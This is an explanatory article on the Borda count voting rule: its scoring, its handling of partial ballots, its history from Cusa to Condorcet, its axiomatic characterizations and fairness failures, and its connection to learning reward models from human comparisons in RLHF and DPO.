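# The Borda count and its use in learning preferences from human rankings

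## What is the Borda count, and how do human rankings enter machine learning?

The Borda count is a voting rule that combines many people's rankings of the same options into one collective ranking. On each ballot, an option earns one point for every option ranked below it, and the option with the most points overall comes first. The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and naval officer, and belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Fox and Bruyns (2025) note in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* that Slovenia uses it to elect two members of parliament, one for the Italian minority and one for the Hungarian minority, and that Major League Baseball uses a variant for its most valuable player award. In machine learning, developers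 train language models on human comparisons of answers, and under certain conditions the standard method for doing this ranks the answers as the Borda count would.

### How the points work

The options being ranked are called alternatives, and can be candidates in an election or a chatbot's possible answers to one question. A ranking lists the alternatives from best to worst, and a preference profile is the collection of everyone's rankings. With m alternatives, the top one in each ranking earns m − 1 points, the next earns m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. An alternative's Borda score is its total points over all the rankings.

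*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The Borda count here gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last. Red gets 7 points, from two first places and three second places. Blue gets 6 from three first places, and green gets 2 from two second places. Red wins, even though a majority ranks blue first.

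The number of points given for last place does not affect the result. Borda himself gave 1 point for last place, which adds one point per ballot to every alternative. The colours would then score 12, 11 and 7, in the same order and with the same gaps. Unequal steps between places, however, can change the winner. The Pacific island state of Nauru elects its parliament with 1 point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third of a point for a third, and so on. With those values, blue would win with 3⅔ points to red's 3½.

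### Why counting pairwise wins gives the same totals

We can also get 7, 6 and 2 by taking each pair of colours, counting how many people prefer each one to the other, and adding up each colour's votes.

| | Votes over red | Votes over blue | Votes over green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

The totals agree because both methods count the same facts in a different order. Suppose one person ranks red above green. In the positional count this adds a point to red, since green is one of the colours below red on that ballot. In the pairwise count it adds a vote to red in the contest with green. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* states this as an identity, which in words runs as follows:

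Borda score of y = sum over voters of (the number of alternatives that the voter ranks below y) = sum over rivals of (the number of voters who rank y above that rival)

The table of pairwise tallies is enough to compute Borda scores, so two electorates with the same tallies get the same scores even if their ballots differ. Nauru's rule lacks this property because the point gaps between its successive ranks are unequal. The property is convenient for machine learning, where most human data comes as comparisons of two answers.

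Raw scores grow with the number of voters and alternatives, so it often helps to rescale them. With n voters, each alternative takes part in n(m − 1) comparisons, which is ten in the colour example. Dividing by ten gives average win rates of 0.7 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0.2 for green. Red's rate means that a randomly chosen voter has a 70% chance of preferring red to a random one of the other two colours. The win rates of all the alternatives average one half, because each comparison has one winner and one loser.

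*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines the Borda score directly as a win rate of this kind, but slightly more generally, allowing some rivals to appear more often than others. This version suits language models naturally, since they produce some answers far more often than others.

### Ties and incomplete ballots

People often can't or won't rank every alternative. Ties are the easy case to score. Two tied alternatives each get half a point for the comparison between them, so someone who likes blue best and is indifferent between red and green gives blue 2 points and red and green half a point each.

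Ballots that stop early are harder. A voter who leaves some alternatives off may consider them equally bad, or may never have compared them. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *The Borda Class*, study ballots that rank only k of the m alternatives and place all the rest below. They examine three versions of the rule, and in each of them the ranked alternatives keep their usual points, from m − 1 down to m − k. The versions differ in what an unranked alternative receives:

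- nothing, under the pessimistic rule
- m − k − 1 points, as if every unranked alternative held the best remaining place, under the optimistic rule
- (m − k − 1)/2 points, the average over the remaining places, under the averaged rule, which the philosopher Michael Dummett proposed

The averaged rule is the one that agrees with pairwise counting when a tie is worth half a point.

In the modified Borda count, leaving some alternatives unranked also lowers the points of the ranked ones. Someone who ranks k alternatives gives k points to the first, k − 1 to the second, and so on down to 1 for the last, and nothing to the rest.

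These choices can change the winner. Suppose the three people who prefer blue rank only blue, while the other two still rank all three colours.

| Rule | Points from a ballot naming only blue | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone ranks everything | – | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Pessimistic | blue 2, others 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Averaged | blue 2, others ½ | 5½ | 6 | 3½ |
| Optimistic | blue 2, others 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
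| Modified | blue 1, others 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Under the pessimistic and averaged rules, blue's supporters get their favourite elected by ranking fewer candidates. Fox and Bruyns discuss this incentive under the untreated count, their name for a rule very similar to the pessimistic one. A voter who lists only one candidate gives that candidate full points and the others none. If enough voters do that, the election becomes a plurality vote, in which the candidate with the most first places wins.

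The pessimistic rule can even elect an alternative that most voters consider the worst. In an example from Terzopoulou and Endriss with nine voters and four alternatives, four voters name only alternative a, and the other five rank all four and put a last. Under the pessimistic rule, a wins with 12 points against 10 for each rival. The averaged rule would give each rival 4 more points, and a would lose.

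The modified count removes the incentive to leave names off. The favourite leads the second choice by one point whether the voter ranks the second choice or stops after the first name. Leaving names off never widens the favourite's lead over any alternative, and it narrows the lead over those the voter would have put near the bottom. The optimistic rule has the same effect. On any given ballot, its scores differ from the modified count's by the same number of points for every alternative, so the two rules always produce the same ranking.

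Fox and Bruyns object that the modified count treats voters unequally. In their example with five candidates, scored from 5 down to 1, a complete ballot gives 15 points in total and a ballot with three names gives only 6. But the point total is a poor measure of influence, since the optimistic rule would give 16 points on that short ballot and elect the same winner. A better objection is that short ballots can put less distance between candidates. With five candidates, a complete ballot puts the favourite four points ahead of the last choice, while a ballot with a single name puts it only one point ahead of anybody. This disadvantages voters who honestly have no view about the rest, and the problem grows with the number of candidates, which reached 66 in the 2021 East Hampton mayoral election.

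Fox and Bruyns prefer the averaged rule, under which every ballot gives out the same total number of points. Ranking fewer candidates then takes points from some rivals and gives them to others, which weakens the incentive to do it but doesn't remove it. When blue's supporters stopped ranking red and green, red fell from 1 point to ½ on each of their ballots and green rose from 0 to ½, which was enough to elect blue.

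### Cusa, Borda and Condorcet

The German churchman and philosopher Nicholas of Cusa described the Borda count in 1433–34, some 350 years before Borda. He wanted the seven prince electors of the Holy Roman Empire to use it to choose a king. Günter Hägele and Friedrich Pukelsheim translate and analyse his text in a chapter of *The Church, the Councils, & Reform*, edited by Christianson, Izbicki and Bellitto (2008). In Cusa's procedure, each elector receives one slip of paper per candidate. He marks the weakest candidate with a 1, the next weakest with a 2, and so on up to the best. All electors use the same ink and identical pens, so that nobody can recognise their handwriting, and they throw their slips into an empty sack. A priest reads the slips out, a teller adds up the numbers, and the candidate with the highest total becomes king.

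Cusa added a rule to guard against self-interest. An elector who was also a candidate would get no slip with his own name on it. Hägele and Pukelsheim point out that this could defeat a candidate whom everyone considers the best. Suppose there are seven electors and ten candidates, and the best candidate is himself an elector. He collects 10 points from each of his six colleagues, 60 in all. If everyone also agrees on the second-best candidate, who is not an elector, that candidate collects 9 points from each of the seven electors and wins with 63. The pessimistic rule has the same fault, since it also counts a missing judgment as zero.

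In 1784, Borda presented a memoir criticizing plurality voting to the French Academy of Sciences. Barnett (2021), in *The French Connection*, translates his main example, in which 21 voters rank three candidates. A has 8 first places, B has 7 and C has 6, so A wins a plurality vote, but the other 13 voters put A last. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a third who is weaker than either. His method gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, so C wins with 47 points, while B gets 42 and A gets 37.

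Borda called this an election by order of merit. He also described the pairwise method and proved that it gives the same result, but advised against using it because the number of contests grows quickly, from 45 with ten candidates to 190 with twenty.

The Marquis de Condorcet, who had arranged for the memoir's publication as the Academy's permanent secretary, answered with a rival principle in his own book of 1785. He also compared candidates in pairs, but used the votes only to decide who wins each pair. Under his principle, a candidate who beats every other candidate in these pairs, now known as a Condorcet winner, should win the election. The margin of each victory doesn't matter, whereas in the Borda count every vote adds to the total.

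Condorcet gave an example in which the Borda count does not elect the candidate who beats each of the others head to head. Among 81 voters, A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and C by 60 to 21. The Borda count still elects B, with 109 points to A's 101, because B beats C by a wider margin than A does.

Condorcet knew that his own principle doesn't always produce a winner. In another of his examples, with 60 voters, A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25, so no candidate wins every contest. Borda point totals can't form a cycle like this, and the same tallies give B 69 points, A 58 and C 53. Condorcet took such cycles as a sign that the voters were unsure, not as a reason to give up on majorities.

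### From human rankings to a trained language model

That last remark reflects Condorcet's general view of voting. He regarded voters as fallible judges of a question with a correct answer, namely which candidate would best serve the common good. Machine learning mostly treats human feedback the same way. According to Halpern and colleagues, the usual methods treat disagreement between people as noise around one shared standard. That is sometimes reasonable, but when people disagree because they want different things, training a model on their judgments amounts to holding a vote, even if the developer doesn't think of it as one.

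The feedback comes from annotators, people who compare or rank a model's outputs to produce training data. Developers use them because nobody can write down everything that makes an answer good, but most people can recognise a good answer. Usually an annotator sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Some developers ask for a ranking of several answers and then split it into pairs. A person who ranks red, green, blue supplies three comparisons: red over green, red over blue, and green over blue. The five people in the colour example supply the fifteen votes in the table of pairwise tallies this way. Splitting the rankings keeps everything needed for the Borda count but loses track of which votes came from the same person. Two people with exactly opposite rankings produce one vote each way on every pair, so the pooled votes are the same whether they ranked red, green, blue and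 its reverse or green, red, blue and its reverse.

The next step is to fit a reward model, a model that gives each answer a single score. It has to cover answers that no annotator has seen, because annotators can only ever compare a tiny share of what a language model might write. The link between scores and comparisons is normally the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores r:

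P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function, so two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. An answer that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. The penalty is close to zero when the preferred answer is far ahead, and it grows steadily as that answer falls behind.

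When annotators disagree, there may be no scores that fit their preferences. In the colour example, 60% of people prefer blue to red and 60% prefer blue to green, so blue's score would have to be about 0.41 higher than each of the others. Red and green would then have equal scores, and the model would predict an even split between them, but all five people prefer red to green. Any three scores will get at least one of these comparisons wrong, so the fitted model is a compromise that depends on the training loss.

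The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well. Chasing the score alone could pull the model a long way from what it had already learned, so the training objective also contains a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, the language model as it was before preference training. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal solution for one prompt:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β·r(y))

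The number β sets how strongly training favors answers with higher scores. If two answers were equally likely before training and their scores differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 10, and about 148 times as likely with β = 50. A small difference in scores can thus almost entirely determine which answer the model gives. The whole procedure, from collecting comparisons to training the reward model and then the language model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

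Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. As *Aggregation* describes, its loss has the same logistic form but replaces the reward with the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the model being trained and its probability under the reference policy.

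## Which fairness conditions does the Borda count meet, and which does it fail?

If training a model on people who want different things amounts to holding a vote, it matters whether the voting rule is fair. Social choice theorists list conditions that a fair rule should meet, such as treating all voters alike, and prove which rules meet them. The Borda count does well on conditions about merging groups of voters; for example, an alternative that wins in two separate groups also wins when they are combined. It also never elects an alternative that would lose to every other alternative head to head. But it can fail to elect an alternative that a majority ranks first, and its ranking of two alternatives can depend on where voters place a third.

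### Four conditions that only the Borda count meets

*An axiomatization of Borda's rule* (Young, 1974) proves that the Borda count is the only rule that meets a particular set of four conditions. The theorem covers rules that take any number of rankings and return one winner, or several if there is a tie.

- Neutrality means that the names of the alternatives don't matter. If everyone swaps red and blue on their ballots, red and blue swap places in the result.
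- Consistency is about merging two separate groups of voters. If the two groups have any winners in common, then exactly those alternatives win when the groups vote together.
- Faithfulness means that when there is only one voter, that person's first choice wins.
- Cancellation means that if every pair of alternatives ties head to head, all the alternatives tie.

Because the Borda count is consistent, an answer that wins in each of two separate pools of annotators also wins when the pools are merged.

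The theorem also relies heavily on consistency. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, notes a later result of Young's: if a consistent rule treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike, it must be a scoring rule, which gives a fixed number of points for each place. Cancellation then determines how many points. If one ballot ranks red, green, blue and another ranks blue, green, red, every pair of colours ties one to one, so cancellation requires all three to tie. Red and blue each get a first place and a last place, while green gets two second places, so the three tie only if second place is worth halfway between first and last. Plurality voting meets the other three conditions but fails cancellation, because red and blue get one vote each and green gets none.

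We can also show directly from the four conditions that red is the only possible winner in the colour example, where two people rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. We do this by adding and removing groups of voters in which all three colours tie. By consistency, such a group never changes the result, because every colour wins in it, so the winners it shares with any other group are exactly that other group's winners.

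1. Add two people who rank red, blue, green and two who rank green, blue, red. These rankings are exact opposites, so among the four newcomers every pair of colours ties. By cancellation all three colours tie, and the nine people must elect whatever the original five would.
2. Among the nine, find one person who ranks red, green, blue, one who ranks green, blue, red, and one who ranks blue, red, green. Each colour holds each place once. Renaming red as green, green as blue and blue as red only shuffles the three ballots among the three people, so by neutrality no colour can do better than another. The nine people contain two such sets of three, and we can remove both.
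3. Three people remain, two ranking red, blue, green and one ranking blue, red, green. Put one of the first two together with the third. By neutrality, red and blue do equally well in this pair, and it turns out that both win. The last person, voting alone, elects red by faithfulness. Red is the only winner in common, so red wins.

To see why green can't win in the pair in step 3, suppose it did, alone or in a tie. Then add two more people who both put green first, one with red second and the other with blue second. Green would be the only colour that wins in both pairs of people, so it alone would win among all four. But any two colours now tie two to two, so cancellation requires a complete tie.

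Step 2 also assumes that it doesn't matter who casts which ballot. This follows from consistency and cancellation, which together make the result depend only on the pairwise margins. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) builds on the same method for any number of alternatives. Any table of margins splits into cycles, which produce ties because of neutrality, and a remainder that the Borda scores fully determine.

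Nitzan and Rubinstein give a version of the theorem for full rankings in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*. They replace faithfulness with monotonicity, the condition that an alternative benefits from gaining support. They also don't require each person's preferences to form a ranking. This is useful for pairwise data, since someone who compares answers two at a time may prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

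### Condorcet losers and Condorcet winners

The Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser, an alternative that loses to every other one head to head. With n voters and m alternatives, a Condorcet loser gets fewer than n/2 votes in each of its m − 1 contests. Its Borda score is the sum of those votes, so it is below n(m − 1)/2. This is the average score, since win rates average one half, so some other alternative must score higher. In the colour example, the average is 5, and green, which loses to both red and blue, gets 2.

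Plurality voting can elect a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses to every other candidate head to head. In Borda's own example with 21 voters, the plurality winner loses to each of the other two candidates by 13 to 8. Merlin (2003), in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, reports that the Borda count is the only scoring rule that never elects a Condorcet loser, though such a candidate can still come second.

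A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in every head-to-head contest, so by the same arithmetic it always scores above average. But it doesn't always come first. Blue, the Condorcet winner in the example, has 6 points and finishes behind red, which has 7. When there are many alternatives, a Condorcet winner can finish as low as next to last.

Nanson's method, from 1882, uses this fact to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. It eliminates every alternative whose score is average or lower, recounts with the rest, and repeats. A Condorcet winner still beats each remaining rival after others are eliminated, so it scores above average in every round and is never eliminated. In the colours example, only green falls below the average of 5 and is eliminated. Blue then beats red by 3 points to 2. Baldwin's method, from 1926, eliminates only the lowest-scoring alternative in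 each round and has the same guarantee. According to Goto and Nakada, the University of Melbourne has used such methods, as did Marquette, Michigan, where they were repealed in 1933 because the counting was complex.

The economist Duncan Black proposed a simpler combination in 1958: elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, and the Borda winner otherwise. This rule elects blue in the colour example. It elects B in Condorcet's example with 60 voters, where the majorities form a cycle. Critics have objected that the rule merely combines two principles. In *A Characterization of Black's Voting Rule*, Barberà and Bossert (2025) answer this objection by deriving the rule from a set of conditions, which they believe nobody had done before.

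Their guarantee makes all three methods violate consistency. We can see this by splitting the nine people from the argument about Young's conditions into groups of three and six. In the group of three, two people rank red, blue, green and one ranks blue, red, green, so red beats both rivals and all three methods elect it. In the group of six, two people hold each of the rankings red, green, blue; green, blue, red; and blue, red, green, so all three colours tie. Consistency then requires the nine people together to elect red. But among all nine, blue beats both red and green by 5 votes to 4, so Nanson's, Baldwin's and Black's methods elect blue.

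This example does not depend on the details of the three methods. Any rule that treats voters alike and alternatives alike must declare a tie in the group of six. If it also always elects a Condorcet winner, it must choose red in the group of three and blue among all nine. No such rule can be consistent, so a developer has to choose between consistency and always electing a Condorcet winner.

### How a majority's favourite can lose

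The Borda count fails the majority criterion, which requires an alternative to win if more than half the voters put it first. In the colour example, more than half put blue first, but red wins. The Borda count also fails Condorcet's stronger requirement that an alternative must win if it beats each of its rivals head to head, as blue does.

An alternative can lose even when a large majority ranks it first. In the worst case, all its supporters rank the same rival second, and everyone else ranks that rival first and the favourite last. If there are m alternatives and a share p of the voters support the favourite, it averages p(m − 1) points per ballot, and the rival averages (m − 1) − p. The favourite is certain to win only if p is greater than (m − 1)/m, which is more than two thirds of the voters with three alternatives and more than 90% with ten.

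All five people prefer red to green, so green should not win, but it still affects whether red or blue wins. Without green, blue would beat red by 3 votes to 2 instead of losing. Blue would also win if red's two supporters moved green to last place.

| What the two supporters of red submit | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, blue | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Red, blue, green | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Red, blue, with green out of the contest | 2 | 3 | – |

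In each row, the same two people prefer red to blue and the same three prefer blue to red. The Borda count therefore fails independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the collective order of two alternatives to depend only on how people order those two. The table also suggests that supporters of red who prefer blue to green could help red by ranking blue last.

Examples like this show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Merlin makes this point about the whole approach, arguing that it isn't clear how much a violation should count against a rule if it occurs in only 1% of cases.

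### Arrow's theorem

Every reasonable rule has trouble with independence. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that with three or more alternatives, no method of turning individual rankings into a collective ranking meets all four of these conditions:

- it works for every possible preference profile
- if everyone prefers one alternative to another, so does the collective ranking
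- no single person's preferences always decide the outcome
- it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives

The Borda count meets the first three conditions. Adding up the points from any set of ballots always produces a ranking, possibly with ties. If everyone prefers red to green, red gets at least one more point than green on each ballot, so red ranks higher. No voter is a dictator, since enough other voters can always outscore any one person. Majority voting, by contrast, satisfies independence because the result for each pair depends only on how voters rank those two options, but it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

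Every rule has to fail some fairness condition, and the Borda count fails independence. But the mathematician Donald Saari, whose work Merlin describes, found that the Borda count has fewer inconsistencies in its rankings than any other scoring rule when some of the alternatives drop out.

The main reason to want independence is to stop weak candidates from deciding elections. Maskin illustrates this with made-up figures for three candidates in the 2016 Republican primaries. In his example, 40% of voters rank Trump first, then Kasich, then Rubio; 25% rank Rubio first, then Kasich, then Trump; and 35% rank Kasich first, then Trump, then Rubio. Trump wins a plurality vote, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters moved Rubio to last place, Kasich would win the plurality vote with 60%. Under the Borda count, Kasich wins in both cases.

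### Maskin's weaker condition

Maskin argues that Arrow's condition does more than stop such spoilers. It also prevents a rule from using any evidence about how strongly people prefer one alternative to another. His replacement compares two preference profiles and requires the same collective order of x and y in both if every voter

- puts x and y in the same order in both profiles, and
- ranks the same number of other alternatives between them in both.

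Arrow's condition has only the first requirement, so Maskin's version restricts the rule in fewer cases. It allows the result to change when voters move another alternative into or out of the positions between x and y. In the colour example, the supporters of red originally rank green between red and blue. They then move green to last place, so Maskin's version permits the change of winner.

The Borda count meets this condition because a ballot with k alternatives between x and y gives the higher of the two k + 1 more points than the lower. If every ballot keeps the same order of x and y and the same k, the difference between their totals stays the same, and so does their order in the result.

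Barberà and Bossert split the difference between two alternatives' Borda scores into the number of voters who prefer each one and the number of alternatives those voters rank in between. Two voters prefer red to blue, and each ranks green in between, so red gets 2 + 2 = 4. Three voters prefer blue to red and rank nothing in between, so blue gets 3. Red leads by 1, which matches the difference between their Borda totals of 7 and 6. If every voter ranked red and blue next to each other, only the number of votes would count, and the Borda count would agree with the majority on which of the two ranks higher.

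Maskin gives a reason to treat an alternative ranked between two others as evidence of a stronger preference between those two. He imagines an observer who sees someone's ranking of three colours and knows nothing else that distinguishes them. The colours have a high, a middle and a low value to that person. If green is ranked between red and blue, the gap in value between red and blue is the full distance from high to low. If green is ranked above or below both, the gap is only part of that distance. The gap is therefore larger on average when green is in between.

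This supports comparing the preferences that one person might have, but the Borda count also compares preferences between different people. One person who ranks red two places above blue cancels out two people who rank blue one place above red. Maskin points out that none of his conditions includes such comparisons, and that they follow only from the conditions combined.

Plurality voting fails the weaker condition. In the primary example, Rubio's supporters don't rank him between Kasich and Trump before or after they move him to last place, but the move changes the winner. Maskin concludes that his condition is strong enough to rule out spoilers. This is true under his definition of a spoiler as an alternative that changes the result by taking first places. Green doesn't count as a spoiler because it never gets a first place, even though blue wins without green and loses with it. The condition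 also doesn't rule out changing the result by adding near-copies of an alternative, known as clones.

Maskin's main theorem is that the Borda count is the only rule that meets the weaker independence condition together with several milder ones. The rule must work for all profiles and treat all voters alike and all alternatives alike. Raising x relative to y must never hurt x against y, and must break a tie in x's favour. If several groups produce the same strict ranking, the alternative at the top must also win when they merge. The result must also be continuous, which roughly means that it can't change from one strict ranking to another without passing through a tie. Almost all standard rules meet these other conditions, so the weaker independence condition distinguishes the Borda count from them.

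The proof assumes a continuous population of voters, and the result carries over only partly to real, finite electorates. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a version for finitely many voters and more than three candidates. With exactly three, Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules that meet the weaker condition and other sensible requirements but are far from the Borda count. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, recover Maskin's result for finite electorates by adding a condition that small changes in voters' preferences must not affect the outcome too much.

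### Should blue have won?

Many defenders of the Borda count value broad acceptability and would say that red deserves to win. All five people rank red first or second, while two of them rank blue last. Red's average place is 1.6 and blue's is 1.8. If everyone has to live with the same choice, red may be better than a colour that divides them.

This argument depends heavily on green. The three supporters of blue put red second because they prefer it to green, and we can't learn anything more from their ballots about how acceptable they find red. Without green, they would rank red last. Beating green is a real point in red's favour if green is a serious option that many groups would be happy with, but it means very little if nobody would consider green. We can't tell which is true from the rankings alone.

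The philosopher Michael Dummett accepted that extra options can change the Borda winner but denied that this is a fatal defect. Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, quotes his defence, which treats the count as a rough measure of how strongly people prefer one option to another that becomes less crude as the number of options grows. With only three colours, the measure is very crude. The case for red rests on two people who put green between red and blue. They may care a great deal about avoiding blue, or they may be almost indifferent among all three colours while the supporters of blue care intensely.

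The case for blue is simpler. If the group chose red and then voted on replacing it with blue, the proposal would pass by 3 votes to 2. Risse discusses the more general argument that majority rule lets the largest number of people get their way. This argument works well for the contest between red and blue, but it doesn't settle the choice among all three colours, because a defender of the Borda count can argue for maximising agreement with pairwise votes instead. Choosing red agrees with 7 of the 10 pairwise votes that involve red, while choosing blue agrees with only 6 of the 10 that involve blue.

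Majority voting also needs a way to deal with cycles. Risse defends Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes. Unlike simple majority voting, this rule always produces at least one ranking. For the colours, it chooses blue, red, green, which agrees with 11 of the 15 votes, while the Borda ranking of red, blue, green agrees with 10.

Another common argument for the Borda count is that it uses more of the information on the ballots. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) objects that counting only first places ignores what voters think about the other candidates, and that relying on pairwise votes discards much of the overall pattern of rankings. The first objection is fair, but the second also applies to the Borda count, since its scores depend only on pairwise tallies. Condorcet's principle does ignore the size of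 each majority, but the two sides' dispute is over whether size should matter.

Saari has made the most ambitious case for the Borda count, and Risse's paper is mainly a reply to it. Saari proposes that removing certain groups of voters should never change the result, because their preferences balance out. One such group is two people with opposite rankings. Another is people whose rankings rotate, such as red, green, blue; green, blue, red; and blue, red, green. Each colour appears once in each place, so Saari argues that none has an advantage. If we accept that both kinds of group can be removed, the colour example reduces to two people who rank red, blue, green and one who ranks blue, red, green, just as it did under Young's conditions. Red then beats blue by 2 to 1, and green comes last. On this view, blue's original majority came from a cycle that should have cancelled out.

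Risse accepts that opposite rankings cancel but sees no neutral reason to remove the rotating ones. In each rotating set of three, two people prefer blue to red and one prefers red to blue. After we add the opposite rankings, blue leads red by 5 votes to 4. Removing the two rotating sets takes 4 votes from blue and only 2 from red, so red wins 2–1. People who care about the places that colours occupy will call this removing a tie, while those who care about majorities will say it removes the votes that made blue the winner.

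Saari also argues that majority voting cannot distinguish rotating rankings from irrational voters. The rotating set produces the same pairwise tallies as two opposite rankings plus one person who prefers red to green, green to blue and blue to red. Saari thinks majority voting produces cycles because it responds to such circular preferences even when nobody has them. Risse replies that both sides are discussing how to combine rankings, so voters with circular preferences have no bearing on which rule is better. The argument also doesn't seem to favour the Borda count on grounds of information, since the Borda count gives the same scores in both cases.

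Risse concludes that both rules are reasonable and that neither side has an argument the other must accept. Borda's rule measures how much support each alternative has, while the majority approach measures how much support each ranking has. Risse's conclusion seems right for the colours. Each argument for red depends on the assumption that green's position tells us something useful about red and blue, and each argument for blue depends on the assumption that it doesn't or that it shouldn't matter. Information from outside the ballots can sometimes settle the choice, such as how green came to be an option and how much the five people care.

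## How well does the Borda count recover a true ranking from noisy judgments?

Some questions have a correct answer that doesn't depend on what people prefer. If the five people were judging which of three paints reflects the most light, we could measure the paints to see whether red or blue should have won. For questions like this, the Borda count takes little computation and is usually accurate. It gives the best guess at the top alternative when people do barely better than chance, and it ranks a whole set about as well as much more complex methods. But in an experiment with thousands of human rankings, it was among the worst rules at picking the single best item.

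### Votes as noisy measurements

In *Objective Social Choice*, Pitis and Zhang (2020) distinguish collective compromise, where voters want different things, from collective estimation, where voters are fallible judges, as Condorcet saw them. In estimation, a rule's fairness matters less than how often it gets the answer right.

That depends on what kind of mistakes people make, so researchers start from a noise model, a description of how a true order turns into the rankings that people report. The oldest one is Condorcet's, which now usually goes by the name of the Mallows model. A voter compares every pair of alternatives and gets each comparison right with the same probability p, which is above one half. If the answers form a cycle, the voter discards them all and starts again. The chance of reporting a particular ranking then depends only on how many pairs it puts the wrong way round:

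P(ranking) ∝ φ^d, where φ = (1 − p)/p and d = the number of pairs on which the ranking and the true order disagree

The number d is the Kendall tau distance between the two orders. Suppose the true order is red, blue, green and people judge 60% of pairs correctly, so φ is 2/3. A voter then reports the true order 28% of the time and its reverse, which gets all three pairs wrong, 8% of the time.

In the Mallows model, every comparison is equally hard, whereas in the Bradley-Terry model, people often misorder answers of similar quality but rarely rank a very bad answer above a very good one.

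### Guessing the best alternative

Under the Mallows model, the probability of a set of independent ballots is proportional to φ raised to the total number of disagreements between the ballots and the true order. The most likely true order is therefore the one with the fewest total disagreements, which is the order Kemeny's rule chooses. For the colours, that order is blue, red, green.

But the most likely order doesn't always begin with the alternative most likely to be best. Each colour comes first in two of the six possible orders, so its probability of being best is the sum of the probabilities of those two orders.

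| Colour in first place | Disagreements with the ballots, for each of the two orders | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 and 6 | 5½ |
| Blue | 4 and 9 | 6½ |
| Green | 10 and 11 | 10½ |

Suppose that all six orders were equally likely before anyone voted. If people judge 70% of pairs correctly, each extra disagreement makes an order less than half as likely. The order with only 4 disagreements then has most of the probability, and blue is the best colour with a probability of 62%, against 37% for red. If people judge only 55% of pairs correctly, each extra disagreement lowers an order's probability much less. Red then leads by 44% to 40%, because the other order that puts blue first has 9 disagreements. The two colours are tied at an accuracy of about 59%.

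Something similar happens with any set of ballots. As p approaches one half, φ approaches 1, and the probability that an alternative is best comes to depend only on the average number of disagreements over all the orders that put it first. Each of those orders disagrees with every vote for a rival over that alternative. The remaining alternatives appear in every possible order, so on average half of the votes between them disagree, and this number is the same whichever alternative comes first. The average is therefore a fixed number minus the Borda score, which for the colours is 12½ minus 7, 6 or 2. The Borda winner has the lowest average, so it is the alternative most likely to be best when judgments are noisy enough.

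Condorcet argued that an alternative that beats every other by a majority is the one most likely to be best. In *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, Peyton Young (1988) replies that this is not strictly true, because Borda's rule sometimes gives a sharper estimate of which alternative is best.

The correction applies to a narrow range of cases, and how noisy the judgments have to be depends on the number of voters. With fifty people in the same proportions, twenty for red and thirty for blue, red is the better guess if people judge fewer than about 51% of pairs correctly, and blue is the better guess above that. Young's result is mainly an argument for using the Borda count with small panels on very hard questions.

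### Which rules are maximum likelihood estimators?

In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) start with a voting rule and ask whether any noise model makes it the maximum likelihood estimator, the rule that picks the answer under which the observed votes would have been most probable. They require that voters make their mistakes independently and that every voter's ranking follows the same probabilities. Without independence, the question would be trivial because every voting rule is the maximum likelihood estimator for some noise model.

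One such model for the Borda count makes the probability of each ranking proportional to 2 raised to the number of points the ranking gives to the best alternative, w. With three colours, a voter then puts the best one first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7. Because the voters are independent, we multiply their probabilities, which adds the points in the exponent. The probability of all the votes together is therefore proportional to 2 raised to the Borda score of w, which is largest when w is the Borda winner. For the colours, the values are 128 for red, 64 for blue and 4 for green, so red is twice as likely as blue to be the best.

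The same construction works for every scoring rule, including plurality, so it doesn't favor the Borda count. It is more useful for showing what we have to assume about people's mistakes when we choose a rule. The Borda count is the right estimator if a ballot becomes less likely by the same factor with each place the best alternative drops, whereas plurality is right if voters who don't rank the best alternative first are equally likely to put it in any lower place.

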